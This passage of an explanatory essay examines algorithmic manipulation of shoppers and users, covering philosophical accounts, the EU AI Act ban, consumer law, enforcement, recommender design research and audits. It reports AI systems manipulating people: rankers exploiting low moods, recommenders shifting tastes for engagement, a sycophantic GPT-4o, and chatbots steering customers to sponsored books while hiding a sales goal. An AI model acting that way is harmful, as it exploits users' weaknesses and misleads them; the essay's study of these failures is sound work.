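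The blanket meets both conditions if earlier customers clicked on such things because they were in no state to think it over. Training kept the pattern because it produced clicks, so in that case the ranker itself manipulates Ana. Showing her the blanket once at random to gather data would not count as manipulation. This account also has the advantage that engineers can test it. For instance, they could retrain the ranker on data from customers who had time to reflect and check whether it still ranks the blanket first.

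But the same kind of selection also happens in cases where "manipulation" sounds like the wrong word. A recipe for salted crisps may stay on sale partly because people eat more than they meant to, yet few would say the crisps manipulate them. Saying that the manufacturer manipulates them doesn't help much, since the manufacturer may not know why the recipe sells.

The next table applies each account to the blanket. In the last column, an analyst has reported the pattern and managers have left the ranking unchanged.

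| Account | Does the ranker manipulate Ana? | Does the shop, before anyone notices? | Does the shop, once managers know? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Susser and colleagues | No | No | Arguably, if leaving it running counts as intending it |
| Baron | No | Only if staff knowingly took the risk | Yes |
| Klenk | Only if software can have aims | Yes | Yes |
| Pepp and colleagues | Yes | No, but it had a duty to take precautions | It has failed in that duty |

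### When nobody at the firm foresaw the effect

People who say that an algorithm manipulates its users may mean that the company does. This interpretation works well when someone chose the effect on users. For example, if a shop instructs its chatbot to push sponsored books and hide that they are sponsored, the written instructions show the shop's intent.

The blanket case is harder to judge, and can be harder still in a large firm. One analyst may know that late-night customers spend more, a manager may have chosen clicks as the algorithm's objective, and someone who handles returns may have noticed that many blankets come back. Together they know enough to recognise the problem, but none of them understands it, let alone intends it, and pooling their knowledge would not create an intention.

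The alternative is to hold the firm to a standard of care. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one version, in which an algorithm is manipulative if its designer did not take enough care to keep it from influencing users manipulatively. Suppose two shops run identical rankers, but one tested its ranker thoroughly and missed the pattern, while the other never tested anything. Oddly, on this view only the second shop would have manipulated Ana, even though she would lose the same £90 in the same way at either.

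Pepp and colleagues avoid this by treating the algorithm as the manipulator and asking separately whether the company took appropriate precautions before releasing it. On this view, both rankers manipulate Ana, and the careless shop deserves more blame. This approach seems better, partly because a firm that is responsible only for what its staff knew has a reason not to check what its algorithm does, and asking about precautions weakens that incentive. In the Sky Betting case, the Court of Appeal left open the possibility of a similar standard in claims about the unfair use of data.

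### The European Union's ban on manipulative AI

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, has banned some manipulative systems since 2 February 2025. The European Commission's first draft covered only subliminal techniques. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, later amendments added manipulative and deceptive techniques, and extended the ban to systems that distort behaviour as a mere effect, even if nobody meant them to. The ban applies only if all of these conditions hold:

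- Someone places an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
- The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
- The techniques have the objective or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group. They must appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision, and lead to a decision that those people would not otherwise have made.
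- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to.

On 4 February 2025, the Commission published guidelines on the ban. They require a plausible causal link between the technique, the change in behaviour and the harm. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the ban authoritatively (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025).

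According to the law firm Freshfields, the guidelines apply the word "purposefully" to techniques that are designed to influence behaviour or that "objectively aim" to do so. This suggests that how a technique works matters as well as what someone intended, even though the word itself seems to require intention. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, a system can fall under the ban even if neither its provider nor the company using it intended any harm. The ban does not apply if the manipulation is incidental and the company took appropriate measures to prevent and reduce it. The guidelines therefore come close to the position of Pepp and colleagues, with a test of the technique and a separate test of whether the company took care.

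Ana's shop would presumably argue that the blanket's appeal to unhappy people was incidental. A regulator could answer that the ranker chose the blanket because of that appeal, and did so for thousands of customers. The regulator seems to have the better argument, although a shop that had looked for such patterns and acted on what it found might still be safe. The ban can also cover techniques that people notice but can't resist, whereas Susser and colleagues require manipulation to be hidden.

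The harm threshold is a bigger obstacle. The guidelines recognise financial, physical and psychological harm, and judge its significance by factors such as severity, cumulative effects, scale, the vulnerability of the people affected, and how long the harm lasts. Suppose the ranker leads 200,000 customers to spend £15 each on things they regret, a total of £3 million. Scale counts, but on the Future of Privacy Forum's reading the effects on individuals must also be significant in each case, so the ban probably wouldn't apply. It might apply to a ranker that encouraged a depressed customer to buy on credit every night for months. BusinessWorld's *EU lays out guidelines on misuse of AI by employers, websites and police* reported, without mentioning this threshold, that websites would not be allowed to use AI to trick users into spending money.

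Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. It has the same requirements of material distortion and significant harm, and again an effect is enough, without intent. The guidelines' examples include a toy that keeps children playing by setting them increasingly risky challenges, and an algorithm that targets advertisements for predatory financial products at people in poor postcodes. The list of vulnerabilities doesn't cover someone who is just having a bad week, though a depressive illness might count as a disability. Article 5(1)(a) can cover weaknesses that the list leaves out.

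Detecting someone's mood does not by itself break the law. The guidelines allow a music service to detect users' emotions and recommend songs to match, as long as it avoids giving them too much depressing music. Advertising that appeals to emotions is also outside the ban if it is transparent and accurate. Inventing facts does not make a chatbot a prohibited system if its maker has warned users that this can happen.

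Responsibility can be divided between a company that supplies a ranker and a shop that uses it. The Future of Privacy Forum says the ban covers both. PYMNTS's *Prohibited Practices Under the AI Act* points out that Article 5 doesn't use the Act's defined terms for these roles, and that the guidelines don't resolve the resulting uncertainty. Fines have been possible since 2 August 2025. For large companies, the maximum is €35 million or 7 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

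### European consumer and interface law

The EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, adopted in 2005, requires member states to let courts or authorities stop unfair practices without proof of intention or negligence. In general, a practice is unfair if it falls short of professional diligence and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. The directive doesn't require significant harm, or proof that anyone's behaviour actually changed. Some tactics are always banned, such as falsely stating that a product will be available only for a very limited time in order to rush people into buying.

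This law is therefore more likely than the AI Act to apply to an ordinary £90 purchase. Its weakness is that it judges a practice by its effect on the average consumer, who might have ignored the blanket. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that this standard may not help when a system designs its messages for one individual. Courts can instead consider the average member of the group a practice is directed at, but it is unclear whether people having a bad week count as such a group, especially if the shop doesn't know that it is targeting them.

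Article 25 of the Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing or running their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users. It may not cover Ana's shop, because a shop that sells only its own stock isn't an online platform under the Act. The article also excludes practices already covered by the 2005 directive or the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. The privacy law also requires fairness, which the European Data Protection Board interprets as ruling out *dark patterns*, designs that steer people into choices about their data that are bad for them.

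EU law mainly requires disclosure for personalised prices. Online sellers must tell consumers when they have used automated decision-making to personalise a price, but they don't have to say which data they used or how much other customers paid.

The planned Digital Fairness Act is meant to close some of the remaining gaps. The Commission consulted the public from July to October 2025 on topics including dark patterns, addictive design and unfair personalisation, and scheduled a proposal for the last quarter of 2026 in its work programme. The European Parliament and the member states would then have to agree on a text, so the new rules are unlikely to apply for some years.

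### The American test and laws on individual prices

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act bans unfair or deceptive acts and practices. A practice is *deceptive* if it is likely to mislead consumers who are acting reasonably, on a point that matters to their decision. It is *unfair* if it meets three conditions:

- It causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers.
- Consumers can't reasonably avoid the injury.
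- Benefits to consumers or competition don't outweigh it.

Neither test requires an intention to deceive or exploit. The false banner about the last pair of headphones is clearly deceptive, whether a person or a bandit algorithm picked the wording. The blanket's listing contains nothing false, so the agency would probably have to argue that the ranking was unfair. Its policy since 1980 has been that a small harm to a large number of people can count as substantial, so the 200,000 customers who each lost £15 might have a better case under American law than under the AI Act. The shop would reply that they could have closed the app. Whether that makes the injury reasonably avoidable depends on how much a low mood weakens someone's ability to resist.

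New York has gone further on individual prices. Since November 2025, its Algorithmic Pricing Disclosure Act has required many businesses that use an algorithm and a customer's personal data to set a price to say so next to that price. The requirement took effect after a federal judge rejected a retail association's argument that it violated free speech. The law applies whatever the seller's reason for personalising the price, so nobody has to prove intent. But it doesn't ban such prices, and it doesn't cover rankings, so a shop that personalises only the order of its products, for example by showing new parents the expensive thermometers first, has nothing to disclose. The law also seems not to cover prices that vary at random, as Instacart said its prices did, because they don't depend on personal data.

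Legislators in California, Georgia, Ohio, Maryland and Illinois have also drafted bills on the practice, and in August 2026 a city councillor in Portland, Oregon, was working on a local rule for groceries.

### Enforcement up to December 2026

The largest cases so far have been about interfaces that people designed. In September 2025 Amazon agreed to pay $2.5 billion to settle the Federal Trade Commission's claims that it had enrolled people in Prime without proper consent and made cancelling difficult. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X €120 million under the Digital Services Act, partly because its blue tick, which anyone could buy, misled users about which accounts were genuine. In such cases, officials can judge a button or symbol by how a reasonable person would understand it, without having to explain how a model came to choose it.

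In February 2026 the European Commission reached the preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act. It objected to the app's endless scrolling, automatic playback, notifications and highly personalised recommender. The Commission said TikTok had failed to assess and reduce the risks to users. That duty is a standard of care, so a breach doesn't require proof that anyone at TikTok wanted to make people compulsive. The finding is an accusation that TikTok can answer, and doesn't establish that the company broke the law.

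No published decision appears to apply the AI Act's manipulation ban to a recommender or a sales chatbot. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment, and without decided cases companies have little to rely on beyond the guidelines. Nobody yet knows whether the Court of Justice will accept that a technique can be "purposefully" manipulative when no person had that purpose, or how much testing a company must do before it can call a learned tactic incidental.

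Proving a violation may be as difficult as interpreting the ban. The ban requires a decision that people would not otherwise have made, and an experiment can show this only as an average over many customers, as with uplift. Because Article 5(1)(a) also covers distorting a group's behaviour, a court might accept such an average as evidence. The court would still have to decide how many of the extra sales came from impaired decisions, and the company that ran the experiment would usually hold the data.

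## Ways to design and test systems that manipulate less

A court can judge Ana's shop only after customers have bought things they regret, but the shop's engineers could act earlier. They could give the ranker a different objective, penalise it for changing people, or train it so that it gains nothing by changing them. They could also test it on real customers. Each approach has problems, often because someone must decide which influences on a customer are welcome.

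### Rewarding something better than clicks

Suppose the shop asks some buyers a month later whether they are still glad of their purchase. In the earlier banner test, 2 per cent of viewers bought headphones after seeing an accurate description, and 3 per cent did after seeing the false claim that only one pair was left. If 90 per cent of buyers who saw the accurate banner are still glad, and 50 per cent of those who saw the false one, the accurate banner produces 1.8 satisfied buyers per 100 viewers and the false one 1.5. A bandit that counts satisfied buyers instead of sales will settle on the accurate banner.

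Few people answer surveys, so platforms train a model to predict everyone else's answers and add the prediction to the ranking score. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) combines the results of a workshop for researchers and platform staff with published and leaked documents. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already used surveys about individual items, such as whether a post was worth the reader's time. One platform said that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, which means they explained only about 4 per cent of the variation in those answers.

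Platforms also score items for quality, for example by marking down clickbait. Several of their experiments gave different answers early and late.

| Change | Early result | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube rewards watch time as well as clicks (2012) | Clicks fall | Retention rises |
| YouTube ranks "trashy" and tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time is down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time is above the comparison group's after three months |
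| Facebook removes some quality scores for a random group | Views are up about 0.4% after one month | Overall activity is down after two years |

Platforms usually test a change for one or two weeks before deciding whether to launch it. Tests that short would probably have favoured the wrong option in all three cases. Longer tests therefore help, at least when people eventually tire of what first attracted them.

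Using surveys to inform ranking can also help. When Facebook began ranking political posts partly by whether users were predicted to call them "worth your time" in a survey, in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12 per cent over 15 days. Switching off the ranking is a poor substitute. In another experiment that year, people with a largely chronological Facebook feed spent 20 per cent less time there, but the share of untrustworthy content they saw rose by 70 per cent, presumably because the ordinary ranking also included quality scores.

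People's answers depend on what they are asked. Workshop participants had often found that asking people whether a post angered them gave significantly different results from asking whether it would anger others. A company can also try several wordings until it finds an innocent-sounding question that justifies what it already wanted to do. Letting people state their preferences through settings avoids this, but few people use the settings. According to an internal Meta document, 0.72 per cent of people hid like counts when they had to switch that option on, while 35 per cent kept them hidden when that was the default.

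A survey also can't detect a fault that the customer hasn't discovered, and neither can long-term retention. The man who bought the useless knee supplement may still be glad a month later that he bought it, particularly if his knee got better on its own.

### Penalising a recommender for changing people

Better survey answers don't necessarily mean that a system has served people better, since it may have changed what they like. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, propose predicting these changes before a company releases a recommender. Their method has four steps:

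1. Collect logs of what people saw and what they chose.
2. Train a network to estimate each person's preferences at every step. The logs don't record preferences, so the researchers assume a rule for how preferences lead to choices, and adjust the network until its estimates predict the choices people made.
3. Let the new recommender show items to a simulated person. The network predicts a choice, adds it to the person's history and repeats the process.
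4. Compare the resulting preferences with changes that the designers regard as safe.

The researchers use two standards of safety. One is the person's original preferences. The other is the preferences she would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which they treat as a rough stand-in for having no recommender. They then value every item she chooses in three ways and add the results:

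score = value by her current preferences + value by her original preferences + value by her preferences after random recommendations

If a feed has given a user a taste for alarming videos, those videos score well on the first term and poorly on the other two.

To test the method, the researchers needed to know people's true preferences, so they simulated the people as well. Each simulated person's taste was a direction, like a compass bearing, and they most valued items that pointed the same way. Everyone's taste started near 130 degrees. People with certain other tastes chose more consistently, so a recommender could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

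| Value of the items chosen | Myopic | Reinforcement learning | Reinforcement learning with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| By current preferences (engagement) | 5.71 | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| By original preferences | 1.99 | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| By preferences after random recommendations | 2.01 | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 9.69 | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Ordinary reinforcement learning got the most engagement, but the items people chose had slightly negative value when judged by their original tastes. Reinforcement learning's total was 35 per cent below the myopic recommender's, which was 40 per cent below the penalised recommender's. The myopic recommender also changed people's tastes, though much less.

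The 40 per cent gap is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers trained the penalised system to maximise the same total they then used to judge it. The table's engagement figures are more informative. Carroll and colleagues describe the loss of engagement as slight, but it was 30 per cent compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, which a business might well refuse to accept. Compared with the myopic system, it was only about 8 per cent.

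A real platform would have to rely on the network's estimates. When the researchers used those estimates both to train and to judge the systems, the penalised one still scored higher, at 15.15 to 7.17. But the unpenalised system's true total was 3.36, so its estimated score was about twice what it should have been. The researchers also chose a setting in which systems could gain by manipulating users, and assumed that they roughly knew how preferences lead to choices. Real people's tastes depend on many other things, including their beliefs about the world.

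### Which changes are safe?

Choosing a standard of safety is a value judgement. If a feed is judged against a person's original tastes, it would score worse for helping a compulsive gambler like RTM lose interest in betting, because his original tastes included betting.

Random recommendations aren't neutral. If most of a platform's videos are clickbait, a random selection will be mostly clickbait. *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (Dean and Morgenstern, 2022) cites an earlier mathematical model in which people move towards content they like and away from content they dislike. In that model, the population splits into two opposite camps even though everybody sees the same randomly chosen content.

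Dean and Morgenstern apply the same assumption to personal recommendations. If p is a person's taste and q is an item, both written as lists of numbers, then after she sees the item

new taste ∝ p + η(p·q)q

where p·q is how much she likes the item, from −1 to 1, and η is how strongly each showing affects her. Suppose she likes cookery videos at 0.1 and η is 0.1. If she sees nothing else, her liking reaches 0.74 after 25 videos and almost 1 after 50. A recommender can therefore earn nearly perfect ratings by picking anything she mildly likes and repeating it. The paper's alternative is to mix items so that their pulls roughly cancel out, which works if the catalogue is varied enough. But this again takes her original tastes as the standard.

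Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that no standard for preventing such manipulation can work without knowing what people want to want. One person may dislike mushrooms but want to enjoy them, while another may enjoy a film but wish she didn't. A recommender could teach the first person to like mushrooms or deepen the second person's guilty pleasure, but only the first change is clearly welcome. People also care how a change comes about, and may accept one that follows from their own reading but resent the same change if a company engineered it.

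One proposed remedy is to ask for consent. If a recommender could predict how an item would change a user, it would ask her before showing it, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content. It could also show her the preferences it has inferred, so that she could tell it that a week of 1970s musicals was an exception.

This is a convincing objection to any fixed standard, but the remedy is a long way off, because nobody can yet predict how one video will affect one person's tastes. A platform could more easily ask people occasionally which interests they want to encourage, though the answers would have the usual faults of surveys. Ashton and Franklin also concede that a recommender might learn to change what people want to want. They think this would be harder, since someone passing a burger bar may suddenly want a burger while still wanting to be healthy.

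### Training as if influence didn't count

Engineers could avoid judging each change by making sure that the system gains nothing from any of them. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to say what would be good for it and easy to harm it on purpose. Political beliefs are one example. They train the system on the effects of its actions that don't pass through the delicate part:

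training score of a post = expected clicks if the feed shows that post, but the user's tastes develop as they would have after a default post

In the two-day example, the recipe gets 0.2 clicks today and the alarming video gets 0.1, while tomorrow's clicks depend on Ana's tastes. If the default is the recipe, tomorrow counts for 0.3 clicks whatever the feed shows today, so the recipe scores 0.5 and the video 0.4. If the default is the video, tomorrow counts for 0.5 clicks, so the recipe scores 0.7 and the video 0.6. The feed shows the recipe in both cases because the worry the video causes no longer raises its score.

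Such a system doesn't try to keep people as they are. The researchers illustrate this with an agent hurrying to an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short one 10, but someone is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the new score takes the long path, but if the person falls in by accident, it takes the short one. A feed of this kind would show Ana more politics if she became interested, whether for her own reasons or because an earlier recommendation had changed her by accident.

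The researchers tested the method in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. People's interests drifted more slowly, and the recommendations stayed about as accurate. But the interests still drifted, because the simulation makes people keener on whatever they see, and an accurate recommender keeps showing them the same topics. Even random recommendations caused some drift. (Context swapping, the earlier remedy, slowed the drift at first but led to more of it later.)

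Removing the incentive is therefore enough only if accidental influence is mostly harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call *stability*. They suggest that political preferences may be fairly stable, since people already face pressure from many directions. But if the posts a person finds most interesting today also happen to radicalise her, a feed that shows her them will radicalise her even without an incentive to do so.

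The method also requires a model of how people would have changed after a different recommendation, which experiments alone generally can't supply. Somebody still has to decide what counts as delicate. The researchers protected people's interests but let the system build loyalty to the service, which they consider a fair reward for good recommendations. The makers of a companion app designed to keep users emotionally attached might justify their product the same way.

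Another gap is that the new score would give the system no reason to prefer informing a customer to misleading her. A false countdown clock works through what she believes, so engineers would have to treat her beliefs as delicate. But an honest description also works through her beliefs, so the score would give the system no credit for either.

### Tests with real people

Platforms already have much of what they need to find out how recommenders affect real users, which simulations can't establish. Several told Cunningham and colleagues that they keep a random group of users on a chronological feed for months or years. Twitter had done so since 2016. Such a platform could test whether its algorithm had changed users' tastes by showing both groups the same posts for a while, if it accounted for users with chronological feeds being more likely to leave.

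The effects may be hard to detect. Changes in ranking have typically moved broad measures, such as well-being and political polarisation, by less than 0.05 standard deviations over one to six months. Reliably detecting a change of 0.05 requires about 6,300 people in each group. If a feed moved 2 per cent of its users by one standard deviation and did not affect the others, the average would move by only 0.02, and the experiment would need about 39,000 people in each group. Auditors should therefore measure effects separately for the people most likely to be vulnerable. These experiments also do not measure any influence a ranking has on what publishers produce.

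Outsiders can learn some things about a platform without its help. Milli and colleagues, for example, used a browser extension to compare Twitter's ranking with what people said they wanted. But a study of this kind records only what a feed shows at one time. The EU's Digital Services Act helps by letting approved researchers request data from the largest platforms to study risks to society, but records of what people saw can't replace experiments that randomly assign what they see.

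Chatbots are easier to audit, because anyone can pose as a customer. Using a second chatbot as the customer can give misleading results. In an OpenAI test where one model tries to talk another into handing over money, GPT-4o succeeded up to 57 per cent of the time. When Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, gave a similar task to people with no special training, 32.4 per cent agreed to pay. The real figure may be lower still, because the participants knew they would not lose any money.

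### Teaching people how a chatbot learns

That comparison comes from an experiment on whether people can learn to resist a sales chatbot's influence. Labels on sponsored products left most of that influence in place, so Fan and colleagues tried teaching people how such chatbots become persuasive. Participants spent about 15 minutes playing the part of a language model in training. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated example answers and picked the reply that would earn the higher reward. A comparison group watched a video about the history of AI.

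Each of the 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that asked for a donation to a children's charity, asked for money without naming a cause, or recommended hotels while favouring certain ones. The training reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42 per cent (an odds ratio of 0.58). If half of the comparison group had given in, about 37 per cent of the trained group would have. The uncertainty range for the odds ratio runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the true effect could be large or close to nothing.

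The trained group gave in less often in all three situations, including the charity appeal, so some of the effect may be a general reluctance to agree with chatbots. The trained group also showed signs of better judgement. Among people who paid, its members gave more to the charity than the comparison group ($72 against $63) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43 against $61).

The hotel results are harder to interpret. Trained participants rated the hotel chatbot as more truthful, which the researchers find encouraging because they class hotel recommendation as ethical persuasion. But the chatbot was promoting selected hotels, and 15 per cent of its sentences appealed to scarcity, so one might have expected people who had just learned how chatbots persuade to trust it less.

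Trained participants rated their own understanding of AI more highly than the comparison group did, but this did not explain why they were harder to persuade. The researchers did not test whether the effect lasts. A 15-minute lesson is short enough to be worth testing in a larger trial, preferably one with real money and a follow-up some months later.

### The rules companies write for their models

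AI companies also publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI reorganised its rules, called the Model Spec, around five values on 29 October 2026 (OpenAI, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*). One is human agency, which means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026).

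OpenAI's updated Model Spec addresses the problem that Ashton and Franklin raised. In a passage quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI warns against a model that "optimizes for immediate approval", which is close to what went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025. It also warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. If a user is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that he may regret it, but he decides whether to send it.

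The October 2025 version of the rules is blunter about manipulation. In it, OpenAI (2025) promised not to allow its models to be used for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that the new version leaves such red lines unchanged. He also complains that many of its new examples have obvious answers and so give little guidance on hard cases.

Selling is a difficult case because a shop has every right to promote its own products, and OpenAI lets businesses that build on its models direct them within limits it sets. The rules have to separate legitimate promotion from manipulation. The e-book experiments suggest that they do not yet do so reliably, since GPT-5.2 was among the models that steered customers towards sponsored books.

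OpenAI says that the models in its products "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). But because the rules are public, researchers could repeat the e-book experiment on each new model and report whether it still agrees to hide a sales goal from the customer.
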